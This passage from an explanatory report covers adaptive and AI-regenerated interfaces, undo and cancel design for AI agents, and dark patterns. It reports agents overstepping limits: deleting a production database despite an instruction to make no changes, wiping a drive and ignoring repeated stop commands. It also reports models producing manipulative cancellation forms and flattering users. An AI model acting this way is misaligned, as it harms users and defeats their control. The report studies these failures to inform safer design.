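A program can also copy the controls it predicts the user will need into a special area that is easier to reach, and leave the rest of the interface unchanged. In this design, called a split interface, the user can select a control from the special area or from its usual place. By contrast, the split menus in the experiments above moved items to the top, so those items were no longer in their old positions.

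Gajos and colleagues compared copying buttons with moving them in a modified version of Microsoft Word. Their split interface copied up to eight buttons to an extra toolbar. The moving interface moved buttons from pop-up menus to the main toolbar, which pushed the neighbouring buttons aside. A third version left everything in place and highlighted likely buttons in magenta. In the first experiment, 26 people used all three versions and ordinary Word to complete flowcharts, colour-code quotations and edit posters about countries. People clearly ranked the split interface first and rated it above both ordinary Word and the highlighting, which many found distracting. The moving interface did not score reliably better than ordinary Word, and some people felt disoriented when buttons vanished from the menus or changed places.

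The tasks in the first experiment required so much thought that the completion times revealed little. In the second experiment, eight people pressed whichever button the screen showed them. They were clearly faster with the split interface than with unchanged Word. They were probably faster with the moving interface too, but that result fell just short of the usual statistical threshold. Copying did well even though the moving interface should have saved more clicks, since it promoted only buttons that were hard to reach, while the split interface also copied some that were already visible. But the two interfaces did not differ reliably in speed, and eight people are too few to show that copying is faster than moving. The case for copying rests more on what people said they preferred.

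Split interfaces give people two places to look, and several of the eight participants complained about this. Some people in the first experiment preferred the moving interface because it put a promoted button close to its original position, where they were likely to notice it.

In *Predictability and Accuracy in Adaptive User Interfaces*, Gajos, Everitt and colleagues (2008) tested whether it matters more that the special area contains the right button or that people can tell what it will contain. The 23 participants used a split interface with eight buttons on the extra toolbar. The toolbar showed either the eight most recently used buttons, a rule that most people worked out, or buttons that changed at random. The researchers fixed the sequence of tasks so that the toolbar contained the right button either 50 or 70 per cent of the time.

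| Toolbar | Contained the right button | Task time | Feeling of control (out of 7) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 50% | 196 s | 3.19 |
| Random | 70% | 176 s | 4.27 |
| Recently used | 50% | 199 s | 4.41 |
| Recently used | 70% | 177 s | 5.05 |

Higher accuracy cut the time by about a tenth, while predictability had no detectable effect. Both made people feel more in control. When the toolbar contained the right button, people used it there 86 per cent of the time in the version that was 70 per cent accurate and 71 per cent of the time in the less accurate one. The researchers conclude that a machine-learning system whose choices users cannot follow may still be worth having if it predicts well enough.

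This is good evidence for generated shortcuts, but it does not show that people can cope with unpredictable controls in general. Only the extra toolbar was unpredictable, and every button also stayed in its usual place. When the toolbar lacked the button they needed, people could glance at it and then use the button where they knew to find it. If an assistant redraws the whole panel, the buttons may no longer have a usual place.

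How often people use a control also doesn't reliably show how much it matters. All of these systems promote what people use often or have used recently. A button for ending a subscription would rarely be promoted, since most people press it once. Older versions of Microsoft Office had "Smart Menus", which hid items that the user seldom chose. A split interface avoids this problem because an item without a shortcut stays in its original position.

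### From menus to generated screens

No study from 2025 or 2026, including the study of Maru, appears to have measured how quickly or accurately people find a familiar control after a model has redrawn the screen. The closest evidence so far comes from the experiments on menus, which differ from generated screens in several ways.

Some of the differences favour generated screens. Many people will see a particular generated screen only once, so they have no memory of it to lose. Like the users of the telephone directory, they may gain from a shorter path. But someone who returns to the same kind of panel every week won't become skilled at using it if the model arranges it differently each time.

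The adaptive menu that could change after every selection is probably the closest comparison to an interface that is regenerated within one conversation. That menu moved only one item into its top section at a time and left the other items in order, while a regeneration may change far more. An eighth of a second per selection is therefore likely to be too low an estimate for a panel that the model redraws completely, although nobody has measured the difference.

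The menu experiments also kept every label the same and told people exactly which item to select. Findlater and McGrenere's program displayed a menu and an item, such as "Drinks" and "Cider", and people looked for that item. Someone who wants to cancel a hotel room has to recognise the right control from its label. If the assistant has renamed it "Change plans", the person may decide that it means something else and keep looking, or press "Remove", which only takes the hotel off the itinerary. Extra search time would measure only part of the trouble caused by these misreadings.

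A change in what a control does is even harder to detect by timing people. If "Cancel" now only closes the panel, as in the weekend-trip example, a practised user still finds "Cancel" in about half a second by the model's estimate. A test that recorded only speed would count this as a success, even though the booking has not been cancelled. In the laboratory, a red cross appeared when someone selected the wrong item, and they had to correct the mistake before going on, but a real booking panel may give no such warning.

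When a control is missing altogether, the user has no clear point at which to stop looking. They search the whole panel, perhaps open a menu or two, and then have to decide whether the button is hidden or does not exist. None of the experiments above included a task that people could not complete. For a lost cancel button, how long people search before giving up and what they then conclude may matter more than the fractions of a second that the menu studies measured.

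### Older people and people who use screen readers

Most participants in these experiments were young or middle-aged and used computers regularly. Findlater and McGrenere's participants were students aged 18 to 39, and those in the 2008 toolbar study were 21 to 44. The oldest of the eight people in Gajos and colleagues' second experiment was 58. Findlater and McGrenere warned that their results might not apply to other groups. They also warned, without having tested it, that people with cognitive disabilities might find adaptive interfaces "entirely incomprehensible".

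The menu-performance model gives a rough estimate of how slower search would affect selection time. Suppose an older person needs 0.16 seconds to check each control, twice the figure in the worked example, but decides between known positions as quickly as in that example. Searching eight controls would then take 1.58 seconds, while finding one in a familiar position after ten uses would take 0.59 seconds. Fixed positions would save almost a second per selection instead of 0.4 seconds. Older people may also decide more slowly or need more practice to learn a position, which would reduce the saving. Only a study with older participants could measure the net effect.

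For people who use a screen reader, software that reads the screen aloud, the menu experiments are an even weaker guide, because they all relied on sight. A screen reader presents controls one at a time, in the order they appear in the program's code. Its users learn that order, along with the headings and button names, and many jump straight to a control by searching for its name. A designer can move "Cancel" across the screen without affecting them, as long as its name and its place in the order stay the same. But a model could also rewrite a panel's code so that it looks identical but presents the buttons in a different order, which would affect screen reader users without a sighted tester noticing.

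Finding a control with a screen reader is also slow. If each label takes a second to hear, going through eight controls takes eight seconds, while a sighted person might need only one second. Regenerating the panel can remove the control the person was on, which may send them back to the top of the page. They may not know the panel is new unless the application has the screen reader announce the change. Renaming a control also causes trouble for people who use voice control, since someone who says "click Cancel" needs a button with that name. Accessibility standards include criteria for consistent order and naming partly for these reasons.

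No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested regenerated controls with older people or screen reader users. However, generated interfaces could help some disabled people a great deal. In earlier research, a program assessed each person's motor abilities once and then generated an interface to suit them. People with motor impairments worked faster and more accurately with these interfaces than with the manufacturers' standard ones. An interface generated this way can also stay the same afterwards, so its user has time to learn where everything is.

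## Can undo and cancel work when the interface keeps being replaced?

Undo can still work however many times the model redraws a panel, if the application keeps its record of past actions outside that panel. But the record helps only with actions that someone can still reverse. Restoring an earlier screen does not refund a payment, and a cancel button that stops the model may not stop a purchase already in progress.

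### The button and the capability

A model that writes a panel's full code can add an "Undo" button without including any steps to reverse a booking. In Gaver's terms, the button is a false affordance. A new panel may also leave out the undo button even though the train company would still refund the tickets, which makes the refund a hidden affordance.

In *Giving Undo Attention*, Abowd and Dix (1992) came to regard undo as a user's intention that a system should support, rather than as a command to build. *Reflections on Undo* adds that people can carry out this intention with any function that recovers the earlier situation. By that standard, a user who wants their money back can use the refund form on the train company's website as a kind of undo, but not an arrow that only restores the previous screen.

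According to Thimbleby (1991), undo is useful only if the user knows they have made a mistake and the mistake can be undone. Regenerating the interface threatens the first condition as well as the second, because a panel showing a wrong date, for example, may disappear before the user notices the error.

Researchers who build AI agents, systems that take actions for a user, have paid little attention to undoing those actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory over time, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined 63 public papers and documents about agents. Forty of them clearly described the tools an agent could use, but only two clearly described a way to recover from its actions. Some of the systems may have recovery functions that their makers did not describe.

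### Four ways to go back

Applications have four main ways to restore an earlier state, and each requires the application to save information before the action takes place.

| Method | What to record beforehand | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear undo | Each action in order, with the old value | Reaches an early action only by undoing all later ones |
| Selective undo | The same, plus enough history to work out how later actions changed things | Does not repair later steps that relied on the mistake |
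| Checkpoint | A full copy of the state | Erases good work done since the copy |
| Compensation | The offsetting action, its cost and deadline, and details such as the booking number | Leaves traces, and some actions have no offset |

Most software uses linear undo. *Interacto* (2021), a paper on a framework for building interfaces, describes the usual design, in which the application puts each command on a stack. Undo takes the top command off, reverses it and moves it to a second stack, from which redo can bring it back. If a user changes the number of guests from two to three, the command must save the "two" before writing the "three". With linear undo, users cannot undo a single earlier command without also undoing everything after it, a drawback Berlage points out in *A selective undo mechanism for graphical user interfaces based on command objects*.

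An assistant also makes it unclear which action undo should reverse, a problem shared editors already have. *Undo and Redo Support for Replicated Registers* (2024) gives an example in which one user colours a rectangle red, then a second user colours another one green. If the first user then presses undo, "global" undo reverses the second user's change, while "local" undo reverses the first user's own. Similarly, if someone types a note to the hotel and the assistant then redraws the panel, global undo brings back the old panel and local undo deletes the note.

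One solution is to keep separate histories. *RaivenTracks* (2026) describes a system for creating charts through conversation. A version tree stores the versions of a chart, so users can return to an earlier design. The control panel has its own undo history, which holds up to 50 small adjustments to the current chart, such as moving a slider. A booking assistant could separate interface redraws from the user's edits in the same way, but it would need a third history for purchases.

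Selective undo reverses one chosen action and keeps the later ones. The application cannot just delete the action from its history, because the current state already includes what came afterwards. *Baseline* (2025) describes a data-versioning system that first computes the action's inverse, the change that would turn the state just after the action back into the state just before it. The system then adapts this inverse to the current state. Suppose a user chooses a window seat and then adds a bicycle space. Undoing the first choice clears the seat and keeps the bicycle space. If the user has since switched to an aisle seat, undoing the window seat has no effect, because the later choice has already replaced it.

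Selective undo works badly when later steps depend on the mistaken one. In *Just Undo It* (2024), people used several kinds of undo while stacking objects together in virtual reality. Selective undo increased their workload and frustration, and it was less helpful for recovery than undoing their own latest steps or rolling back the whole scene. Travel bookings have similar dependencies, since changing a train may leave the hotel booked for the wrong night.

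### Choosing a checkpoint

A checkpoint saves a whole state so the system can return to it in one step. For an agent, that state includes both the model's context and the files or applications the agent has changed. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the two together. If a travel assistant restored only the conversation, it would have no record of a booking that the user still had to pay for.

The latest checkpoint can be the wrong one to restore. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) defines recoverability as a system's ability to choose both a saved state that is still fit to use and a permitted next action, or to refuse to continue automatically. In the paper's example, an agent saves an approved document, then an edited version that fails a check. After a crash, a system that restores the latest copy will resume from the rejected version.

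The researchers tested this with 20 pairs of runs on real files. In every pair, the simple system restored the rejected version and the system that checked eligibility restored the approved one. Yet all 40 runs ended with a valid document because a model repaired the text afterwards, so a test of the final result alone would have missed the error. The researchers supplied the rules and chose the rejected versions deliberately, so the experiment does not measure how often such errors occur in practice.

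Even when a saved state is sound, continuing from it can be unsafe. If a payment request times out, the payment may still have gone through, and trying again could charge the user twice. Zhang and Liu's rules therefore forbid continuing automatically when the outcome of an external action is unknown.

### Compensation

When an action has already affected another company or person, restoring the application's own data is not enough. Compensation is a form of forward recovery, which the textbook *Human-Computer Interaction*, by Dix, Finlay and colleagues, describes as accepting the current state and working from there towards the desired one. For example, someone whose sneeze has knocked down a house of cards can only rebuild it.

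In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem gave compensation a standard structure called the saga. A saga divides a long transaction into steps and pairs each step with another that offsets it. If the fourth step fails, the program compensates for the third, then the second, then the first. *POLAR* (2026) describes how a system called SagaLLM applies this to AI agents by preparing the compensating actions when it plans the work.

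*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes a system that logs every tool call as "pending" before making it. If something fails later, the system looks up a compensating action for each call and fills in the details from the log. When it finds no such action, it assumes that the tool had no side effects. This is dangerous for a booking assistant, because the system would treat a non-refundable hotel booking as having no side effects when the user most needs a warning about it. The architecture in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) is safer because it classifies actions in advance as compensable, partly compensable or non-compensable and requires explicit authorisation for the last group.

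### The reversibility classes R0 to R4

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes a more detailed scale with five classes, which an application assigns before the agent acts. The examples in the table come from the weekend trip.

| Class | Meaning | Suggested policy | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside changes | Act freely | Look up train times |
| R1, restorable | The exact earlier state can come back | Act, then notify | Edit a private itinerary after saving a copy |
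| R2, compensable | A further action reaches an acceptable state at a known, limited cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget | Buy a refundable ticket |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time | Change who can open a shared travel account |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall or make up for the result | Never act without authorisation | Send the hotel a private message |

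An action qualifies as R1 only if the earlier state was recorded in full, the person or agent can restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Because of the last condition, sending information to someone is R4 even if the sender can delete the message later.

Waghmare and Sufi applied the scale to 536 tools, which are functions, such as "create file" or "issue refund", that programs offer to AI models through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard. Each tool has a base class that reflects its broadest effect, but rules can change the class for particular inputs. For example, a file-editing tool can count as R0 when it only shows a preview. If an action has several effects, the most serious one determines the class. An unrecognised tool is R4 unless trusted information supports a lower class.

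By default, a gate between the agent and the tools then prompts the user to approve R2, R3 and R4 actions and leaves the application's existing permissions in force for R0 and R1. A company can lower an action to R1 by saving the earlier state first, unless the action is a disclosure. If the save fails, the original class applies again.

Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 recorded runs of an agent doing ordinary tasks and found that the gate would have requested approval about 1.6 times per run, almost exactly as often as a simple rule that requires approval for every change. The gate's benefit was in runs that included attacks. Among 29 cases where the researchers could identify the harmful action, the gate would have stopped all 29 for approval, while the simple rule would have stopped 18. The extra 11 depended on treating a visit to a web page as a possible way for data to leak.

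MCP already lets developers attach hints to a tool, such as "read-only" or "destructive". Waghmare and Sufi converted these hints into classes for 481 tools, and 118 of the classes differed from the researchers' own labels. The hint-based class was more cautious in 85 cases and less cautious in 33. The hints cannot express compensation, so none of the 13 tools that the researchers labeled R2 received that class. For 20 tools, an application that relied on the hints would have skipped an approval that the labels required.

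The labels are drafts. Sufi reviewed 148 of them, mostly by approving ratings that an AI proposed. Only 75 of the new ratings matched the original labels, and 67 were more severe. Some of the disagreement was about whether to assume that an outsider might see a change. The comparison therefore shows that hints leave out information about recovery, but we can't use it to calculate their error rate.

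### Where simple undo failed

Waghmare and Sufi also tested whether common recovery methods work. In one test, an agent edited a file, and then a person changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy removed both edits. A three-way merge, which compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file, removed only the agent's edit. When the agent and the person had changed the same line, the merge stopped and left the file unchanged.

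In Git, a system that programmers use to track versions, the agent saved a change and a colleague then saved another. The standard command for stepping back one change removed the colleague's change from the project's history and left the agent's in place. In a database test, deleting a table that the agent had created made the database look exactly as it had before, but it also destroyed a row that someone had added since. A check that compared only the starting and final states would have missed that loss.

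The tests on unsaved text are probably the most relevant to users of generated panels. The researchers typed drafts into a web page, closed the tab and then reopened it. Text in a plain field returned in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. An editor that allows formatting came back empty in all three browsers. When the page had saved every change on the device, the full draft returned in all three. The tests covered closed tabs, not redrawn panels, but an application that replaces a text field without first saving its contents cannot rely on the browser to restore them.

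### Controls between delegation and shutdown

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence of how recovery fails outside the laboratory. The team searched 3,754 records in two public databases of AI incidents for those involving agents, and checked 950 candidates against news reports. They kept 695 in which something went wrong between a deployed agent and the people using or encountering it. Two researchers described what had gone wrong in 200 of these and grouped the descriptions, revising the groups more than 16 times and ending with 12 types of failure. To test the definitions, they coded 139 incidents independently and reached good agreement. They then divided the remaining incidents between them.

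Three of the types concern control at different times. Before or during an action, users may be unable to limit what the agent does (81 incidents). They may also try and fail to stop it or hand over to a person (42). Afterwards, they may be unable to repair the result (42). These figures do not show how common each failure is, because one incident can count under several types and publicly reported cases probably over-represent severe harm.

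Wang and colleagues found that users could easily hand over authority but had few ways to limit it. The available controls were mostly all-or-nothing. When the design company Figma found that its Make Design tool kept copying Apple's weather app, for instance, it turned off the whole feature. Written limits were unreliable too. A company founder told Replit's coding agent to make no changes, and it deleted the production database anyway. Such an instruction is only part of the text that influences what the model does, whereas the application can enforce a limit by withholding a permission.

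Whether an action can be undone also depends on what it leaves intact. When a user asked Google's Antigravity agent to clear one project's temporary files, it deleted an entire drive with a command that bypasses the recycle bin, so adding an undo button afterwards could not have restored the files. Wang and colleagues conclude that designers have to provide for reversal when they decide what an agent may do.

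### What "cancel" can stop

While an assistant is working, "Cancel" can refer to at least four things, and a user who presses it will rarely know which.

Pressing cancel may stop the application from drawing the panel, possibly leaving it half finished, while the model and any purchases continue in the background. Or it may stop the model's reasoning, so that the model proposes no further steps, but a request it has already sent to the train company still goes ahead.

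A cancel button may try to stop a tool call, such as a request to make a booking. This works if the request has not left the application or if the other service accepts cancellations. Otherwise the application can only stop waiting for the reply, which leaves it unclear whether the booking was made. An honest message would be "Checking whether your booking went through", and the assistant should not try again until it has confirmed whether the first request succeeded.

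Finally, cancelling may reverse what the assistant has already done. GNOME's *Shotwell Architecture Overview*, a design document for a photo manager, describes a command that changes many photos and, if the user cancels partway through, undoes the changes already made. A photo manager can do this because it controls the photos, but a travel assistant would have to request refunds and might not get all of them.

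A stop command can fail even when the user's intention is obvious. Wang and colleagues describe an incident in which an agent built on OpenClaw began deleting a Meta employee's email. She repeatedly told it to stop from her phone, but it deleted more than 200 messages before she reached her computer and ended the program. In another incident, a coding agent deleted a company's database and its backups in about nine seconds. A working stop button would hardly have helped, and only a limit or an approval step set up beforehand could have.

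### Previewing a rollback in TaskVM

*Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) describes TaskVM, a prototype that gives users more precise controls over an agent that operates other applications. Users can see and edit what they want to change, what must stay the same and what the applications currently show. In the paper's example, an agent postpones a project briefing by a day. The calendar entry and the announcement should change, but a flight the user has already booked should not.

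A model generates parts of TaskVM's interface, but a separate program stores the record of actions and the checkpoints, so redrawing the controls does not have to affect what the user can undo.

When a user pauses TaskVM, it stops at the end of the current step. Each time the user changes the goal, TaskVM starts a new numbered period, called an epoch. If the model was still preparing an action for the old goal, TaskVM discards that action when it arrives. Actions already sent to another application stay in effect.

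TaskVM labels each action as reversible (clearing an unsent form), compensatable (sending a mistaken notification, which a correction can offset) or irreversible (deleting an archive). If the user asks for a rollback, TaskVM reviews its completed actions and shows a preview before changing anything. The preview lists the steps TaskVM would restore or replay and flags effects it cannot offset automatically. Items that cannot be restored appear locked, with a badge explaining why.

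Yang and colleagues count a finalised payment as irreversible. That fits the non-refundable hotel room but is too strict for refundable train tickets, which belong in R2. Whether a payment can be undone depends more on the seller's terms than on whether money has moved.

In automated tests, TaskVM restored the earlier state in four of the six trials that required it. Two simpler agents, which had no restore function, failed in all eight of their trials that required it. TaskVM also passed every check on 21 of the 36 tasks, compared with 18 for the more accurate of the other two, but it took about 2.2 times as long (19,960 seconds against 9,010).

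The researchers also asked 37 people to supervise an agent through TaskVM and through a chat window. Both versions replayed the same recorded work, so differences in the agent's skill could not affect the ratings. People rated their control over recovery at 5.56 out of 7 with TaskVM and 4.63 with chat. Eleven of them used rollback in TaskVM, 17 times in total, and 13 of those uses came in tasks that did not call for it. Only two people used it in the chat version. However, attempts to correct the agent succeeded equally often in both versions, in 18 of 35 scored cases. These results are evidence that people will use visible recovery controls and feel more in control with them, but not that the controls help people correct more mistakes.

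### Pressing undo after two redraws

Suppose the user planning the weekend trip has confirmed the train, the hotel and the travel club trial. They have moved a museum visit to Sunday and typed a note to the hotel about arriving late. They ask about breakfast and then about luggage storage, and the assistant redraws the panel each time. Then they realise they booked the wrong weekend and press "Undo".

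If the application treats each redraw as an action, linear undo brings back the breakfast panel, and a second press brings back the panel before that. The user sees earlier versions of the trip, but every booking stays in place. Restoring a checkpoint from before the purchases would be worse, because it would show an unpaid trip with a "Confirm" button, and the user might pay again.

The user wants to reverse the purchases but probably wants to keep the museum plan and the note for the right weekend. No single operation does this. The application has to look up each purchase in a record that the redraws have not changed, check the seller's current terms and show the user the options, as TaskVM's preview does.

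| Item | What undo can do | An honest label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Train tickets | Cancel them and request the refund (R2) | "Cancel train and request full refund" |
| Hotel room | Give up the room without getting the money back, or ask the hotel to change the dates (R3) | "Cancel room: no refund" and "Ask hotel to change dates" |
| Travel club trial | End it before the renewal date (R2) | "End trial now: no charge" |
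| The user's edits | Restore them if the application saved them before redrawing (R1) | "Restore my edits", or "These edits were not saved" |

"Undo all" should not run every available cancellation. In the hotel example, cancelling would lose the room without a refund, while the hotel might agree to move the booking to another weekend. The label would also have to change if the user had a legal right to withdraw from the purchase.

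The trial is easy to end, but the order of cancellations may matter. A saga would end the trial first, because the user started it last. If the membership discount applied to the train fare, the assistant should check whether ending the trial affects the refund. Ending the trial does not take back the personal details the user gave the club. After the renewal date, "no charge" would be false, so the label would have to state the fee and whether the club refunds it.

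The interface should merge the edits into the current itinerary rather than fully restore the earlier version, since the user may have changed the itinerary again after the first redraw. If the assistant has already sent the note, restoring the text field would not change the hotel's copy, so the label should read "Note already sent. Send a correction?"

Button labels also have to stay accurate after the user presses the button. Yang and colleagues point out that a screen showing a changed booking does not prove that the airline has processed a refund. The same applies to the train, so the panel should show "Refund requested" until the train company confirms the payment, and the next redraw should keep that status.

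## Do AI-generated interfaces steer users against their interests?

AI models have produced manipulative screens without being asked to. When researchers had four models write parts of an online shop, more than half of the results contained at least one deceptive design. An assistant may behave differently when it generates a booking panel for its own user instead of a page for a shop.

Companies have deliberately hidden cancel buttons for decades because customers who can't find them keep paying. A model trained on those companies' websites may reproduce this design in the interfaces it generates, though a cancel button can also go missing by accident.

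### Dark patterns and the controls they affect

A dark pattern is a design that steers, deceives or obstructs users against their interests or intentions. Harry Brignull, a user-experience designer, coined the term in 2010. Researchers and regulators then drew up their own lists, often with different names for the same trick. In *An Ontology of Dark Patterns Knowledge*, Gray, Santos and colleagues (2024) merged 262 entries from these lists into a shared vocabulary with three levels: five broad strategies, 25 more specific approaches and 35 techniques that someone could point to on a screen.

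Four of the strategies bear directly on whether users can find and use a control. The examples in the table are invented.

| Strategy | How it works | Example from the weekend trip |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Obstruction | Makes a task harder than it needs to be, so that people give up | The panel starts the travel club trial with one tap, but the user has to phone to end it |
| Interface interference | Favours some actions and makes others confusing or hard to find | "Confirm" is a large green button and "Cancel" is small grey text |
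| Forced action | Demands something extra before the user can continue | The user has to join the club to see the train times |
| Sneaking | Hides, disguises or delays information that would change the user's decision | The renewal fee appears only after the trial has begun |

The fifth strategy, social engineering, uses social pressure and common biases, as when a countdown timer hurries a buyer.

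Some dark patterns closely match the ways a regenerated panel can fail. A "roach motel" is easy to get into and hard to leave. "Forced continuity" makes it hard to notice or cancel a subscription. *Playful but Persuasive* (2025), a study of children's apps, lists "feedforward ambiguity", a mismatch between an interface's cues and its outcomes. A "Cancel" button that only closes the panel fits that description, whether or not anyone intended it.

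### How much a design can change a decision

In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021) tested how much such designs change people's choices. They offered American adults a data protection plan of doubtful value, free at first and then with a monthly fee, and randomly assigned each person to one of three designs.

The control group could accept or decline. The mild design presented accepting as the recommended choice and offered "Other options" instead of a plain refusal. People who then refused had to say that they did not want to protect their data. The aggressive design showed people who tried to refuse further screens about identity theft and made them wait before they could continue.

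About 11 per cent of the control group accepted the plan, compared with 26 per cent of those who saw the mild design and 42 per cent of those who saw the aggressive one. The aggressive design angered people, but the mild one did not. The mild design worked better on people with less education.

A company that wants more subscribers without more complaints therefore has a reason to prefer the mild version. These tricks are also small enough that a model could produce them by accident. In a panel that looks different every time, users would hardly notice one extra step before "Cancel" or a decline option that makes refusing sound like a bad decision.

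In a second experiment, Luguri and Strahilevitz compared individual techniques. Hidden information, trick questions and obstruction were especially effective, while messages urging people to act at once did not make them more likely to accept. A count of dark patterns is therefore a poor measure of harm unless it separates them by type.

### An audit of 1,080 shopping components

*Deception at Scale* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, xAI's Grok 3 Beta and DeepSeek-V3. The researchers asked each model to write 15 common components of an online shop, such as a search panel, a shopping cart and a form for cancelling a membership. They used three versions of the prompt. One stated no interest to serve, one listed nine business goals, such as higher sales and more time on the site, and one listed seven usability rules, such as clear feedback. Each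 model wrote each component six times under each version, for a total of 1,080 components.

The components used only HTML and CSS, so the researchers could not follow what happened after a click. Instead, they had each model explain its visual choices, say what would make the component appear and describe how people could interact with it. Four people with a background in interaction design coded the components and explanations using Gray and colleagues' ontology. They disagreed a good deal at first and wrote a handbook with clearer criteria. Their final agreement score averaged 0.82, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The researchers counted a deceptive design only if at least two coders had found it.

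The coders found at least one deceptive design in 603 components (55.8 per cent) and two or more in 330. When the prompt didn't say whose interests to favour, 52.5 per cent of components had at least one.

The rate of deceptive designs depended heavily on the type of component. All 72 banners advertising deals contained one, as did 96 per cent of membership sign-up forms and 82 per cent of membership cancellation forms. The rate was 7 per cent for order tracking and 6 per cent for search panels. These rates combine all three sets of instructions.

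Many cancellation forms tried to deter customers by stressing what they would lose. One warned that customers who left might not get a promotional price if they rejoined. The most extreme offered only a "Pause Membership" button, with no way to cancel.

The coders also added a technique called "no way back" to the ontology. It appeared in 31 components, including sign-up windows without a close button and carts that didn't let shoppers remove items. The coders applied the label only when the model had described the component as a window on top of the page, because otherwise users might have been able to leave with the browser's back button. Someone using a panel inside a chat may have a similar problem, because the back button could take them out of the whole conversation.

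The headline figure probably overstates the harm. About a fifth of the 1,061 deceptive designs used colour to influence people, such as a red button meant to create urgency, and many designers would call some of these ordinary emphasis. Hidden information and obstruction were among the techniques that worked best in Luguri and Strahilevitz's second experiment, but the coders found hidden information 114 times, often in a sign-up form with no privacy policy, and obstruction only 37 times. The cancellation forms are more worrying than average because they had a high rate of deceptive designs and the customers who need these forms have already decided to leave.

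The prompt also told the models to make each component closely resemble a real shopping site. No one requested deceptive designs, but real shops use many of them, so a faithful imitation would include some. An assistant instructed to help its user might produce a fairer design.

The audit also cannot show whether models are worse than human designers. Chen, Shen and colleagues compared their results with *Dark Patterns at Scale* (2019), a survey of about 11,000 shopping websites. Interface interference made up 63 per cent of the deceptive designs from the models but under 6 per cent of those on the human-designed sites, where social engineering accounted for 91 per cent. These are shares of the deceptive designs found, so they do not measure how often each group produces one. The older survey also used an automated search of page text, which could easily miss a manipulative colour.

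### What instructions can change

Chen, Shen and colleagues then tried three further prompts on Gemini and DeepSeek, using six of the 15 component types. One was an instruction to avoid deceptive or manipulative designs, another described what such designs do, and the last listed human values such as autonomy, privacy and informed consent. The table shows the share of components with at least one deceptive design.

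| Instructions | Four models, 15 component types | Two models, six component types |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No stated interest | 52.5% | 54.2% |
| Business goals | 68.3% | Not reported |
| Usability rules | 46.7% | 56.9% |
| Avoid deceptive designs | Not tested | 48.6% |
| Description of deceptive designs | Not tested | 45.8% |
| Human values | Not tested | 38.9% |

Only the effect of the business goals is clear. The other differences, including the drop to 38.9 per cent with human values, could be due to chance. That drop came entirely from Gemini, whose count fell from 22 of 36 components to 11, while DeepSeek's stayed at 17. The six component types did not include the cancellation form, so we don't know whether a better prompt would have given customers a proper way to cancel.

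The goals that raised the rate were ordinary. None of the nine mentioned deception, and a manager could write "minimise abandoned carts" without meaning to trap anyone. A user normally can't see or change such an instruction.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages may not hold for newer ones such as the GPT-6 models behind Intelligent UI. Better models will not necessarily produce fairer screens. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 Beta, which the researchers describe as reasoning-oriented, had the highest rates, about 61 and 60 per cent, compared with 46 per cent for DeepSeek-V3. The researchers suspect that reasoning helps a model refine a deceptive strategy, but a comparison of four models that differ in many other ways can't establish that.

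### Steering through conversation

An assistant can also steer people with the text around a panel. It could draw "Join" and "No thanks" at equal size, then tell the user that they clearly have an eye for a bargain. Someone who inspected only the buttons would find nothing wrong.

For *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2026), Shi, Xiao and colleagues interviewed 34 regular chatbot users, all under 30, about 11 such techniques. For each technique, participants read two answers to the same request, one manipulative and one neutral. In one scenario, a user asked which colour of light would help them sleep. Both answers recommended warm colours, but the manipulative one also suggested particular lamps and gave their prices.

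On average, participants noticed about 7.5 of the 11 manipulations. Thirty-one spotted the lamp recommendations, but only 17 noticed excessive flattery and 19 noticed a needlessly long answer. People missed techniques that resembled normal helpfulness, or paid little attention to the wording because they had the answer they wanted. The interviewers had asked whether anything felt manipulative, so people would probably notice less in everyday use, without that prompt.

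Noticing a technique did not always put people off. One participant thought an inflated compliment was harmless, and some liked being asked uninvited personal questions. But only one of the 31 people who noticed the lamp recommendations preferred the answer containing them, which suggests that young users dislike hidden selling once they notice it.

Participants blamed different parties in different scenarios. When a chatbot posed as a licensed counsellor, 22 blamed the company or its developers, eight the model and two the user. When a chatbot gave academic references that appeared to be invented, 13 blamed the model and 11 the company. Six people blamed the user for being taken in by flattery. One participant said a disclaimer put the company in a "grey area".

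Shi and colleagues argue that responsibility should rest with the organisations, whatever users believe. But users who blame a missing cancel button on a quirk of the model, or on their own carelessness, may be less likely to complain to the company that could fix it. The study did not test this, and its participants judged written examples in which they had nothing to lose.

### What regeneration adds

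If a shop hides its cancellation link, a customer can complain and an investigator can open the same page to check. In *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits*, Sun, Vekaria and Nithyanand (2026) used an AI agent to look for dark patterns on 456 data broker websites. But a generated panel may no longer exist by the time anyone investigates. Repeating the request may produce a panel without the problem, which neither confirms nor disproves the complaint.

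If an assistant leaves out "Cancel" in one panel out of 20, and each redraw is independent, an inspector who checks a single panel has a 95 per cent chance of finding nothing wrong. A user who sees ten panels has about a 40 per cent chance of getting at least one without the button.

Personalisation makes the panels even harder to compare. *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026) reports that 20 people who judged the same 600 pairs of generated screens had an agreement score of only 0.25. The researchers built a method that learns a new user's taste from a few such judgements, and 12 new users preferred the resulting screens to the alternatives. That use is benign and based on what people said they liked. A company could train a similar system on what people bought. The system might learn that one user gives in to discounts and another to a long cancellation process,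 and neither user would see the pressure applied to the other.

Users also cannot tell why a button is missing from its absence alone. The model may have left it out by chance, since a model can give different answers to the same prompt. In that case, the button may return in the next panel.

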